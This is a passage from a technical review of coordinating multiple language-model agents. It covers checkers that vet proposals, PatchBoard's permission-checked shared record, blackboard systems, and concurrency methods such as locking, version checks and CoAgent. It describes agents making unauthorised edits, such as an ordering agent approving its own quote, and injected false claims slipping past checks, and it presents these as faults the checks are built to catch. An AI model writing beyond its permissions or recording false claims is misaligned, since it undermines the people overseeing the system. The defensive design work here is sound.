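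The perfect score with the added sentence needs careful interpretation because the sentence gave the agent the answer, not just the missing event. It had the form "the current head is X", where the head is the version in force. The tool that could read any event was a more demanding test, since the agent had to retrieve the event and work out its consequence, and the agent still scored 40 of 40. A matching tool that returned only visible notes left the score at 13, so having a tool helped only when it could retrieve the missing fact.

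The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 when it could see the event to between 0.35 and 0.45 when it couldn't, not far above its actual chance of being right, which was one in three. For this model, a drop in confidence could be a useful signal to stop and ask.

Heng also reports a companion study by the same author, with 80 new tasks from the same generator and two of Anthropic's models. When the prompt named the version in force, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each got all 80 right. When it didn't, Opus got between 13 and 21 right depending on the condition, and Haiku between 0 and 6, compared with about 27 expected by chance. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version that had been in force before the hidden event, which was always wrong because the event always changed which version was in force.

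Both models could have done better by choosing evenly among the three possible versions. Model quality therefore mattered even with the fact missing, but a better model could improve results only up to the best that guessing can achieve. Haiku's habit might have worked well in an ordinary log, where most events don't change the version.

In the experiment, one agent receives one question at a time. When several agents share a budget, seeing the right number may not be enough. Most of Heng's teams still overspent even though they could see a live count.

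### How much a checker must remember

The same logic applies to the code that checks proposals, but this checker needs more information than an agent does because it must judge whatever the agents propose, whereas an agent only has to find one action that is valid in every look-alike world. If the checker stores only a summary of the situation, it can safely accept only actions that are valid in every world matching that summary. To judge every proposal correctly, it must have different summaries for any two worlds whose sets of valid actions differ.

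The checker therefore needs one summary for each different set of valid actions. Suppose the workshop's balance can be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 500, and agents may propose an order of any whole-dollar amount. Each balance allows a different set of orders, so there are 501 sets, which take nine bits to tell apart. If the checker only has to rule on a single order for $480, it needs just one bit, which records whether the balance is at least $480.

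Storing only that single bit has a drawback, which Heng covers in a further theorem. After another agent spends $10, the checker has to re-read the balance to determine whether the bit should change, while a checker that stores the whole balance can subtract $10. To stay correct without re-reading the world after every action, a checker must store everything that could affect whether the next action and later ones are valid.

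### Choosing which fields to keep

Whitehead and Ballard noticed that most of the detail in a full description of the world is irrelevant to an agent's task, but that the agent has to understand the task before it can tell which details matter. A system designer has a similar problem, because a real system may have hundreds of fields it could record.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of fields is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Heng's proof uses one of these problems, Set Cover, where the aim is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The proof has one reference situation in which only action A is valid, and one situation for each item in which only action B is valid. Each set becomes a yes-or-no field that is "yes" for the items it contains and "no" for everything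 else, including the reference situation. A field then separates an item's situation from the reference exactly when its set contains that item, so the fewest fields that make a checker exact correspond to the fewest sets that cover the list.

The difficulty grows with the number of fields. With twelve there are only 4,096 combinations, and a computer can try them all. For larger problems, Heng proposes a loop that finds a sufficient set without promising the smallest:

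1. Start with the current fields, or with none.
2. Look for two possible situations that have the same values in those fields but different valid actions.
3. If there is such a pair, add the cheapest field that separates it, then search again.
4. When no pair remains, try removing fields, starting with the most expensive, and keep each removal only if no such pair reappears.

In the workshop, the loop might first find a project with $500 and another with $50, and add balance as a field. It might then find two projects with the same balance but only one approved quote, and add approval as a field. The method adapts an established technique from program verification. Each round adds a new field, so the loop must end. If it finds a pair that no available field can distinguish, it reports the case as unresolved, and someone has to find a new source of information.

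The result holds only for the rules in force at the time. If the balance changes, it has to be read again. But a new rule may depend on a field that nobody was recording, so the loop has to run again. Checking whether the recorded values are still current would not reveal the missing field.

### What happened when the rules changed

Heng tested the loop on 200 simulated projects, each with a purchasing budget and about twelve fields that a checker could use. At first, a purchase needed ordinary approval and enough money. From step 12, hazardous materials also needed special approval, and from step 24, purchases above a threshold needed a cleared vendor. In 50 projects, a purchasing freeze began at step 32, but no field recorded it. One value changed at random at every step. Each project ran for 40 steps, giving 40,000 decisions in total, and the action was valid in 11,161 of them.

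Each field had a cost from 1 to 4 to stand for the space it takes up.

| What the checker used | Cost, compared with all fields | Invalid actions accepted | Valid actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Original fields and original rules | 19.5% | 3,961 | 0 |
| Original fields, updated rules | 19.5% | 0 | 2,618 |
| Fields from the loop, old values | 28.0% | 5,244 | 5,580 |
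| Fields from the loop, current values | 28.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 25.5% | 0 | 0 |

A checker that kept the original rules accepted about one in seven of the invalid actions. Giving it the new rules but not the new fields made it safe, but it blocked nearly a quarter of the valid actions, which a checker with every field would have allowed. In all 50 projects with a freeze, the loop correctly reported that it could not resolve the case.

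The zeros for the loop follow from its design, because the simulation was small enough for the program to examine every possible situation. The costs are more informative. Outside the freeze period, the loop chose 3.5 fields on average and cost 11% more than the smallest sufficient set, while a standard shortcut for Set Cover cost 37% more. The study used no language model, so it gives no evidence about whether agents make better proposals from a smaller context.

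Needing fewer fields may also help the checker less than the agents, because ordinary program code can read twelve fields almost as quickly as four. A smaller set is more useful when the fields have to fit into a model's context or when privacy rules limit what an agent may see.

### How often do real tasks look like this?

Both the theorem and the loop need a list of possible situations and the actions valid in each. In the simulation, that list came with the rules. In an ordinary workshop nobody has written it down, and the answer can depend heavily on what the list includes. Moses gives the example of a lamp switch. A switch in the "on" position is enough to establish that the lamp is lit if the bulb can never burn out and everything else works, but not if the bulb might have burnt out.

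If the list of possibilities is too short, the check gives false confidence. For example, if nobody thought of a purchasing freeze, the loop would certify a set of fields that can't be used to detect one. Heng accepts that no procedure can protect against a change outside the model. But if the list includes too many possibilities, such as the supplier having gone bankrupt this morning or the quote being a forgery, every action can look unsafe. Somebody has to decide which possibilities to take seriously, without help from the theorem.

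The hidden-event tasks also favour the theorem more than most office work would. They had three equally likely possibilities, no clue to tell them apart, and no credit for declining to answer. A purchasing agent can often ask a person, and its context may contain hints, such as a recent email about tight funds. With such hints, the two situations no longer look alike, and a stronger model may use evidence that a weaker one overlooks.

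Heng gives no figure for how often agents lack a deciding fact in ordinary use, and the failure counts described earlier were not designed to measure this. Pitre and colleagues found that a search tool reduced failures, but they tested it on questions that depend on several documents, not on ordinary work. Some facts that agents lacked in Rehman and colleagues' bug reports may have been available from another agent or a simple lookup.

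Researchers could get a more direct estimate by reusing the design of the hidden-event experiment. They could take a sample of failed runs from ordinary work, add the fact that seems to have been missing from each, and rerun the same model several times. They would also have to check whether the original context already implied that fact, because a reminder can help an agent that already had the information. A failure would count as a case of missing information if the model succeeds only with the added fact and the context did not already imply it. Failure both with and without the fact would suggest a problem with the model's reasoning, or another missing fact that the researchers had overlooked.

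## How does a checked shared record work?

Once a missing fact has a source, the system needs somewhere to keep it. The workshop could put its drawing version, quotes, approvals and orders in one record that all three agents use. Every agent could then find the same facts there, but any agent could also enter mistakes, so program code has to control what goes into the record.

### From blackboards to language models

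Shared records of this kind are about fifty years old. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, identifies Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976, as the first "blackboard system". Corkill (1991), in *Blackboard Systems*, compares the design to human specialists sitting beside a large blackboard. Someone writes the problem on the board, and the specialists watch until one of them sees enough there to contribute. That contribution may give another specialist what they need to continue.

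In the software, the specialists are independent programs called knowledge sources, which might be sets of rules or neural networks. They exchange information only through the board, so a developer can add or replace one without changing the others. When the board changes, a separate control component identifies the programs that could respond, compares their estimates of what they would contribute and the computing resources they would need, and chooses one to run. *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (Hayes-Roth, 1985) treated this choice as a problem that another group of specialists could solve on its own blackboard.

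Researchers have revived the design using language models. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) use a model as the control component, which reads the board and picks the agents for the next round. Each chosen agent receives the whole board in its prompt, and the harness adds the agent's reply to the board. The process ends when a "decider" agent gives an answer, or after four rounds.

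The system averaged 81.7% across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The best rival team of agents in the main comparison scored 80.6%, and a single model told to reason step by step scored 80.1%. The gains are small, and the models date from 2024. *The Agent Board* (2026) also puts a language model in control, so agents can state in ordinary prose what they are waiting for.

### Why shared memory is not enough

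Corkill notes that the blackboard model doesn't restrict in advance what can go on the board. This flexibility was one of its attractions, but it is riskier with language models because they can write almost anything. In Han and Zhang's system, the agents decide what to write. A critic agent points out errors, and a cleaner agent removes messages it considers useless. Both are language models, so they may leave a wrong statement on the board or remove a correct one.

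Suppose the workshop used such a board and the ordering agent misread a message and wrote "quote approved". The other agents could not tell this from a real approval, so sharing the memory would only spread the mistake.

According to *S-Bus* (2026), the popular frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI have no rules about which agent owns which part of the shared state, which leaves developers to handle the problem. A sample blackboard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) settles conflicts by keeping the entry with the higher confidence score, which defaults to 1.0. A wrong entry can therefore replace a correct one that has a lower score. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing it, and it calls validation "the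 missing gate".

A shared store also doesn't ensure that agents read it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with interdependent tasks all looked at their shared store at the start, when it was still empty. After their partner had written something, 99 of 100 agents using the model gpt-6-astra looked again if their instructions included one particular clause, compared with none of 100 without it.

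### How PatchBoard sets up a task

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts both what agents read and what they write. Its agents propose edits to a shared record instead of sending each other messages, and the harness accepts or rejects each edit.

Before the agents start, a language model called the Architect reads the user's request and writes a blueprint for the task. The blueprint contains:

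- a schema for the shared record
- for each agent, its instructions, the parts of the record it may read and write, and a limit on the size of its context
- workflow rules that determine which changes to the record start which agent.

The harness compares the blueprint with a template that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand. It rejects a blueprint that refers to an undeclared agent or to a part of the record that the schema doesn't define. Every context limit must be finite, and every workflow rule must consist of a trigger, a condition and an action.

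For the workshop, the record might start like this:

```
{
  "budget": 500,
  "drawing": {"part": "bracket", "version": 3},
  "quotes": [],
  "orders": []
}
```

The schema would require every quote to have an identifier, a supplier, a unit price, a quantity, a drawing version and a status of "unreviewed", "approved" or "refused". The agents' permissions might be:

| Agent | May read | May write |
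|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Drawing, quotes | New quotes |
| Approval | Budget, drawing, quotes | The status of an existing quote |
| Ordering | Budget, quotes, orders | New orders |

The blueprint can also register invariants, which are conditions that must hold after every commit. The three invariants here require that orders total no more than the budget, that every order cite an approved quote and match its price, and that every new quote start as unreviewed.

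On an agent's turn, the harness builds a limited view from the parts of the record that the agent may read. The view also includes the relevant part of the schema, any unresolved items the agent depends on, and the reasons for recent rejections. If the view exceeds the size limit, the harness prioritizes active fields and recent changes, and replaces older collections with summaries that keep their identifiers. After 200 quotes, for example, the approval agent might see only the three that await review. It can request an older quote through the same patch interface, and the harness can include it in a later view.

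### How the harness judges a patch

The record above uses JSON, a common text format for structured data. Agents propose changes to it as a JSON Patch, a list of operations, each with a location in the record. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013) defines six operations: add, remove, replace, move, copy and test. A test checks a field without changing it, and the patch fails if the field does not have the expected value. PatchBoard normally lets agents add, replace and test, and reserves removal for privileged roles.

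Let S be the current record and Δ a patch from agent a. The harness applies Δ to a temporary copy of S, which produces a candidate record Ŝ. It accepts the patch only if all five parts of this rule are true:

Accept = Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, W_a) ∧ (Ŝ ≠ ⊥) ∧ Valid(Ŝ) ∧ Inv(S, Δ, Ŝ)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The five parts are:

1. **Syntax:** the patch is well formed and uses only permitted operations.
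2. **Permission:** every location it changes is in W_a, the set of places where agent a may write.
3. **Clean application:** the edits can be carried out without an error, which the rule writes as ⊥. A test case in Docs.rs' *json-patch 2.0.0*, a software library, shows one such error: a patch tries to add a field inside an object that doesn't exist.
4. **Schema:** the candidate record has all the required fields, with values of the right kind.
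5. **Invariants:** the change from S to Ŝ breaks none of the registered conditions.

Suppose the pricing agent obtains a quote of $48 each for ten brackets and proposes this patch:

```
[
  {"op": "add", "path": "/quotes/-",
   "value": {"id": "Q1", "supplier": "Hill Steel",
             "unit_price": 48, "quantity": 10,
             "drawing_version": 3,
             "status": "unreviewed"}}
]
```

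The hyphen at the end of the path means "add this to the end of the list". The patch is well formed, and the pricing agent is allowed to add quotes. The list of quotes exists, so the edit applies. The new quote has all six required fields with suitable values. It starts as unreviewed and there are no orders yet, so the invariants hold.

The harness therefore commits the patch. It logs the patch, the agent that proposed it, the event that started that agent, and short digital fingerprints of the agent's view and the new record. A workflow rule then starts the approval agent because there is a new quote to review.

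Before the approval agent has replied, the ordering agent proposes this:

```
[
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/quotes/0/status",
   "value": "approved"},
  {"op": "add", "path": "/orders/-",
   "value": {"quote": "Q1", "total": 480}}
]
```

The number 0 refers to the first quote in the list. The patch's syntax is correct, but the ordering agent doesn't have permission to change a quote's status. The harness rejects the whole patch, including the order, even though the agent is normally allowed to add orders, so the record doesn't change. The log shows that the patch failed the permission check, and the ordering agent will see the reason in its next view.

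Only the permission check stops this patch. Both edits would apply cleanly, the resulting record would fit the schema, and the order would stay within the $500 budget. The order would also cite an approved quote, because the patch itself marks the quote as approved. Checking the finished record can't detect that the wrong agent gave the approval.

Permissions can also leave a gap. The pricing agent is allowed to add quotes, and each quote includes a status, so it could add one already marked "approved" without violating its permissions. In the workshop, the invariant that new quotes start as unreviewed prevents this. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which one agent adds draft claims and another updates their status. A system like that needs the same protection, which someone has to think to include.

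### Does the record help agents finish their tasks?

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a benchmark of tasks in a simulated home that agents explore through text. One task is to put a clean apple on the dining table. The researchers chose 126 games from six types of task and ran each system five times on each game, for 630 episodes per system. An episode succeeded if the agents finished the task within 20 steps.

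They compared PatchBoard with teams of agents built in LangGraph, which organises work as a graph of steps, and in Flock, a blackboard framework. All three used Alibaba's Qwen-plus model at temperature 0.

| System | Episodes solved | Success rate | Tokens per solved episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 of 630 | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 of 630 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 of 630 | 30.8% | 368,300 |

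The figures for tokens per solved task are the average number of tokens per episode divided by the success rate. Multiplying them by the success rate gives about 38,500 tokens per episode for PatchBoard and about 39,500 for Flock. PatchBoard therefore uses fewer tokens per solved task than Flock almost entirely because it solves more tasks.

The large differences in success can't be attributed entirely to the checks. The LangGraph team had a supervisor directing a planner, an actor and a critic, while the Flock team had only a planner and an executor. Each episode also had a 60-second limit, which could have penalised teams that called the model more often. The five runs of each game are not independent tasks, so the sample is less varied than 630 episodes might suggest.

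Two further comparisons test the effect of shared memory more directly, one with a plain blackboard and the other with a blackboard that used structured JSON but lacked PatchBoard's full set of controls. Agents solved fewer episodes with either blackboard than with PatchBoard. They also used far more tokens per success with the plain blackboard, and the structured one closed much of that gap. This suggests that structure saves tokens and that permissions and checked commits help agents solve more episodes.

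The researchers also removed parts of PatchBoard one at a time. Success fell most, and by similar amounts, when they removed either the schema and patch interface or the limited views. Removing the schema and patch interface also more than doubled the tokens used per success. Removing other components had smaller effects. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling what agents read, not only from rejecting bad edits.

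In a test of limits on view size, agents did best with the smallest, 1,000 characters. Limits of 2,000 and 4,000 characters cost more per success without improving the success rate, possibly because irrelevant information distracted the agents. The test included no smaller limit, so the best one for ALFWorld could be lower. ALFWorld's household tasks need few facts, though, and a 1,000-character view might leave out something essential in a software project.

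A sample run shows that the system still relies partly on model judgement. After cleaning the apple, the actor tried to put it on the dining table before going to the table. The verifier agent, which is a language model and not a fixed rule, caught the mistake. The system logged the rejected action, and the actor went to the table and finished the task. Program code could also have checked the move, because ALFWorld lists the actions available to agents at each step.

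### Which errors still get through?

To test the checks directly, Zhang and colleagues introduced 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and the two blackboards. The first four rows below show the share of faults that got into the record. The last row shows the share of repetitive loops that the system stopped, so higher is better.

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured JSON blackboard | PatchBoard |
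|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong location or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The zeros mainly confirm that the acceptance rule's code works as designed. The structured blackboard's result for unauthorised writes is more informative. The blackboard kept out most malformed data but accepted about half of the unauthorised writes, because data in the correct format can still come from the wrong agent.

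To stop loops, the PatchBoard harness looks for repeated invalid patches, edits that change nothing, and records that return to an earlier state. It can then retry, start a different agent or end the task.

False claims are harder to stop. PatchBoard accepted 86 of 200 (43%), fewer than either blackboard. A false claim can satisfy the schema, so the schema cannot explain the improvement. The verifier agents may have caught some of the false claims.

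A schema check can't distinguish true claims from false ones because it uses only the record. Suppose the pricing agent records a unit price of $48. In one case the supplier quoted $48, and in another it quoted $84 and the agent swapped the digits. The patch and the record are the same in both cases, so the harness must either accept the false price or reject the true one.

Code can still catch a false claim that contradicts something else in the record. For example, ten brackets at $48 each don't add up to an $840 order. If the record contains no contradiction, the harness needs outside evidence, such as the supplier's original email. Getting that evidence, and correcting a false fact that other agents have already used, requires more than a schema.

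Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested three systems on 240 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which agents answer questions from supporting passages. The systems gave correct answers about equally often, but Flock made the smallest share of unsupported claims. PatchBoard's valid records did not make its factual claims better supported than those of the other systems.

### How do other systems check shared information?

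*StructAgent* (2026) puts more emphasis on evidence. Its planner works from a typed record that divides a task into milestones, each pending, verified or reverted. The planner and the agent that carries out the actions may propose progress, but only a separate verifier can mark a milestone as verified. The record then stores the reason for the decision, the method and the evidence, which can include files, web addresses and command output. For "save the report as a PDF", the verifier could check that the file exists instead of trusting an agent's claim to have saved it.

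*Double Your AI Agents success rate. Without changing the LLM*, a newsletter article about StructAgent, reports that the Qwen3.5-27B model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, rose from 31.6% to 62.2% when the model worked inside the system. It also reports that, in the failures the researchers examined, the verifier made nearly as many mistakes as the acting agent. The verifier can run a defined check or judge from what it observes, so requiring evidence doesn't make every verdict deterministic.

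*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proposes a design in which agents submit actions in a typed format and a guard checks them against the rules, the budget and other conditions. A person may change a rule or authorise a new action, which the guard also checks, but cannot turn a failed check into a pass. In the workshop, a manager who wanted to spend $530 would have to raise the budget first, which leaves a record of the decision.

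*Sly Data* (2026), from the consulting company Cognizant, describes a different approach. In Cognizant's agent framework, agents and tools exchange approved fields through a private channel outside the model's prompt. In the airport example, an agent that tracks whether an aircraft's engines have stopped needs a flight number, a gate and the aircraft's status. When another agent calls it, the tracking agent can read these values from the channel instead of relying on a retelling of the conversation.

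How much protection this gives depends on which value takes priority. Cognizant's sample code uses the flight number supplied by the model and reads the private channel only if that number is missing, so a wrong number from the model would override the correct one. To make the channel authoritative, developers would need to reverse the order or reject any call in which the two values differ.

### What does a checked record cost?

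The checks need few tokens. Zhang and colleagues broke down the 40,300 tokens used in the apple task. The schema extracts, limited views and patch instructions took 600, writing the blueprint took 2,800, and choosing actions took 26,100. The blueprint is written only once, so it would take up an even smaller share of the tokens in a longer task.

Designing a good schema takes more effort, because agents can't record useful information if it is too restrictive and can change things they shouldn't if it is too loose. In the workshop, a schema with no field for delivery dates would prevent the pricing agent from recording that the cheapest supplier can't deliver until next month.

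PatchBoard lets a language model do this design work, so the blueprint that the checks depend on can contain the same kinds of mistake they are meant to catch. The harness can check that the blueprint has the right form, but not that its rules are sensible. If the Architect gives the ordering agent permission to approve quotes, the harness will allow those approvals. It will also allow overspending if the Architect leaves out the budget rule.

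Writing every schema by hand would avoid some of these mistakes, but on ALFWorld, schemas that the Architect wrote for each task led to more successes and lower costs than fixed ones. A reasonable compromise would be for people to write the rules on money, permissions and safety, and for a model to add the fields each task needs. People could also review a blueprint before any agent starts work.

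Some tasks are hard to divide into fields. ALFWorld has clear objects, locations and goals, but Zhang and colleagues expect software engineering, scientific research and long pieces of writing to need richer schemas and more complex checks. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that deliberately keeps its blackboard as plain text. Fresh model calls work on one problem in sequence, and each reads notes about the best answer so far, verified facts, assumptions and open questions. The surrounding program does not parse the notes, so it can't check whether the facts listed as verified have been verified.

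A system can combine both formats by keeping critical facts in checked fields and the agents' reasoning in notes. The workshop's record could include a notes field that accepts any text. If an agent wrote "approved by phone" there, other agents might believe it, but the harness would still block the order until the quote's status changed.

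## How can agents be kept from acting on out-of-date facts?

The workshop's ordering agent can still buy the wrong brackets even with a checked record. If an engineer replaces the drawing after the approval agent approves a quote, an order that cites the old quote still fits the schema, matches an approved price and stays within the budget. None of the workshop's three invariants compares the quote's drawing version with the current one, so the harness accepts the order.

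A designer could add a rule for drawings, but an agent may rely on dozens of facts, and someone would have to foresee each one that could change. Database designers have more general methods. They control or record what each program reads, so that no change to it goes unnoticed.

### Taking turns, or appearing to

The usual goal is serializability, which means that the result of several agents working together matches the result of those agents working one after another in some order. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this into two requirements. Each agent must have read what it would have read in that order, and the shared state must end up as that order would have left it.

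Suppose the workshop has 20 brackets in stock. One agent adds a delivery of 10 while another subtracts the 5 used that morning. The count should end at 25 whichever agent goes first. But if both agents read 20 before either writes, the count ends at 30 or 15, depending on which writes last.

Serializability allows any order, so an agent can still act on an out-of-date fact. Suppose the ordering agent reads version 3, the engineer issues version 4, and the agent then places its order. The result is the same as if the agent had finished before the engineer began, so the run is serializable, but the workshop still has the wrong brackets. To prevent this, the system has to match the order in which changes actually took effect.

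Locking can keep agents from acting on out-of-date facts. Before an agent reads an item, it takes a shared lock, which lets others read the item but not change it. Before it writes, it takes an exclusive lock, which stops others from reading or changing the item. It holds all its locks until it commits, so the engineer couldn't issue version 4 until the ordering agent had finished. If two agents each wait for a lock that the other holds, they deadlock, and the system has to cancel one of them.

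The other way is to let agents work without waiting and check for changes at the end, which database designers call optimistic concurrency control. Every item has a version number that goes up when the item changes. The harness records the version of each item an agent reads in a list called the agent's read set. It holds back the agent's changes until the commit, then compares the recorded versions with the current ones. If they all match, the harness applies the changes in the same indivisible step as the comparison. If any differ, the agent has to start again.

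Heng proves that version checks give the same result as taking turns in the order of the commits, under three conditions:

- the read set contains everything the proposal depended on
- an unchanged version number means an unchanged value
- the check and the write happen in one step.

The proof takes one commit at a time. Suppose the shared state so far is the same as if the agents had taken turns. The next proposal passes only if everything it depended on still matches what the agent read. The agent would therefore have made the same proposal if it had started its turn now, given the same random draws in the model. Applying the proposal therefore produces the same state as one more turn would.

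The first condition is the hard one for language models. If the ordering agent read a quote five steps ago, that quote belongs in the read set of its order, even if the final tool call doesn't mention it. An agent's decision can also depend on something that doesn't exist yet. If it orders from the cheapest of three quotes and a fourth arrives, the version numbers of the original three stay the same. The list of quotes needs its own version number to catch this.

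### Why slow models make both methods costly

Yang and colleagues point out that database transactions finish in microseconds. Agents are much slower, so a lock that would delay another program for an instant can delay an agent for a whole task. Version checks avoid this wait, but a failed check discards all the model's work since it started, wasting the money spent on those tokens.

Blocking and restarts both become more common when agents read widely, such as by searching entire code repositories or listing everything in a system before they settle on what they need. With locking, each of these reads can block someone else, and with version checks, a change to any item the agent read can force a restart, even if that item had no influence on the agent's decision.

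Both methods also assume the system can hold back or reverse changes. Lyu and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails for agents that manage live services. An agent repairing a running service has to apply a change and see its effect before choosing the next step, so the harness can't keep the change in a private buffer until the repair is finished.

Developers have simpler options, but each has a drawback. Running one agent at a time is safe but slow. Giving each agent different files to edit doesn't control what they read. Giving each agent its own copy of the project postpones the problem until someone merges the copies, and a merge that compares lines of text can produce a program that doesn't run. Developers also can't give each agent its own copy of a live service.

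Some agents don't need these safeguards. Heng applies an old rule for parallel programs: two agents can safely work at the same time if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. The workshop's pricing agent doesn't meet this condition, because it reads the drawing that the engineer changes. It can wait for the engineer, which takes longer, or work in parallel and check the drawing's version at the end, in which case it may have to redo its work. The workshop can also attach a drawing version to every quote, so that the quote still refers to the version that was priced if the drawing changes.

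### When agents only add information

A result called the CALM theorem describes when programs on separate machines can do without coordination, meaning any waiting for one another to settle what has happened. The name stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Hellerstein (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, a paper written with Peter Alvaro, explains it. A program P is monotonic if extra input never removes anything from its output:

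if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

According to the theorem, a program has a consistent implementation without coordination exactly when it is monotonic.

The paper compares two tasks that look alike. In the first, several machines search for deadlocks, and each machine can see only some of the programs that are waiting for one another. A machine that finds a closed loop of waiting programs can report it at once, because information from other machines can't invalidate the finding. In the second, the machines look for stored objects that no program uses any more. A machine may see no link to an object, but another machine may hold one, so all the machines have to confirm that they have no further information before anyone deletes the object.

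In the workshop, "a supplier has offered brackets for under $50" remains true as more quotes arrive, but a lower quote from another supplier could make "Hill Steel is the cheapest supplier" false.

Careful design can reduce the need for coordination. An online shop can store the items that customers add to a basket and the items they remove as two lists that only grow. Its servers will then eventually agree on the basket, whatever order the messages arrive in. At checkout, though, a late message could change what the customer buys. To prevent this, the customer's browser can list all its earlier updates in the checkout request, so that each server can wait until it has received them.

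The original proof covered only a restricted class of database programs. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outputs. Under the extended theorem, a system needs coordination when it makes a decision that permanently rules out another possible outcome. In a three-voter election where two candidates have one vote each and one vote is outstanding, officials can announce "no majority yet" without coordination, because that is consistent with any later result. Closing the polls at that point requires coordination, because it prevents either candidate from winning. Similarly, agents can collect quotes without coordination but need it to place an order.

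Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to an experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which language-model agents planned travel using a shared notebook they could only add to. With the notebook and an agent that directed the conversation, the team passed 25% of tasks, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook worked without locks because no agent could edit or retract an entry.

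That argument holds for the contents of the notebook, but not for what agents do after reading it. If an agent books the cheapest flight listed so far, the next entry may list a cheaper one. *Keeping CALM* itself notes that this kind of consistency doesn't guarantee that a reader sees the latest value. A record that only grows therefore keeps agents from overwriting one another's entries, but they can still act on out-of-date facts.

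### Two correct agents and a faulty test release

Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of computers. Each program has a deployment, which specifies the image (its packaged code) and how many copies to run. A faulty update had left three deployments, including one called geo, on the wrong image.

Agent A's job was to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B was preparing a canary release, a test version of geo that would later receive a small share of users' traffic. B's instructions were to copy whatever image geo was using.

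| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the deployments and finds three on the faulty image |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads geo's image, which is still faulty |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary with the same image |
| 8.2 seconds | A restores the correct image on the three deployments |

Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the faulty image. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary on its list and repaired it too. Neither order leaves the canary on the faulty image, so the run was not serializable.

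The agents changed different deployments, so assigning each agent its own objects to edit would not have helped. The mistake also raised no alarm, because the canary was set to run no copies until the release began.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This slightly overstates the case, since A's final check listed the new canary and A decided that it was outside the incident. A more thorough agent might have looked at the canary's image, but a system that depends on an agent happening to do so isn't predictable.

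### Notify, repair, undo

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, uses a language model's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan, which ordinary database programs cannot do. When a fact changes, the harness notifies the agents that have read it, and they repair their own work.

Agents that rely only on notices of changed facts can keep reacting to each other's updates forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. The first agent then learns that y is now 4 and changes x to 2, while the second learns that x is 4 and changes y to 2. These changes trigger new notices, so the agents keep halving the values.

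CoAgent prevents this by fixing the order of the agents before they start and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. If the agent responsible for x comes first, it sets x to 4 and receives no notices about changes to y. The other agent receives notice that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if the agents had taken turns.

The rest of the protocol maintains this order while all the agents work at once:

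- **Reading:** an agent sees changes made by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it.
- **Writing:** a change takes effect immediately. If an earlier agent's change arrives after a later agent has already altered the same object, the harness undoes the later change, applies the earlier one and then restores the later one on top. If the later change simply replaced the old value, the harness only has to record the earlier change.
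- **Repair:** an agent that receives a notice decides whether its plan still holds, and redoes only the steps that relied on the old value.

Undoing a change requires preparation, so every tool that changes something has one part that saves what a reversal would need, a second that makes the change and a third that reverses it. A tool for deleting a database, for example, first saves a copy. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be reversed, so the harness holds them back until every earlier agent has committed. The workshop's bracket order would therefore have to wait for any earlier agent still working on the drawing, much as it would with a lock.

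In the canary case, A came first in the order. As soon as A repaired geo, the harness notified B, which had already read the faulty image. B checked geo again, saw that only the canary's image was affected and corrected it with one command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change.

The whole run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents took turns and 31.8 when they ran without coordination and got the wrong result. Locking took 53.1 seconds. The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the system cancelled B's work and made it start again. Version checks took 63.7 seconds, because B failed its check after finishing and had to discard about 32 seconds of work. B failed the check because its opening survey of the cluster had put everything A repaired into its read set.

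### What the ten workloads showed

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten workloads, five made from office tasks and five from cluster-repair tasks. Each original task was for a single agent, so the researchers wrote a second task that conflicted with it. They ran each method ten times per workload using DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model, and counted a result as correct if it met written conditions based on the two possible orders of the tasks.

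| Method | Correct results | Speed compared with taking turns | Token cost compared with taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | About the same |
| Locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04× | Substantially higher |
| Version checks | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | About 5% below taking turns | 1.4× | 1.15× |

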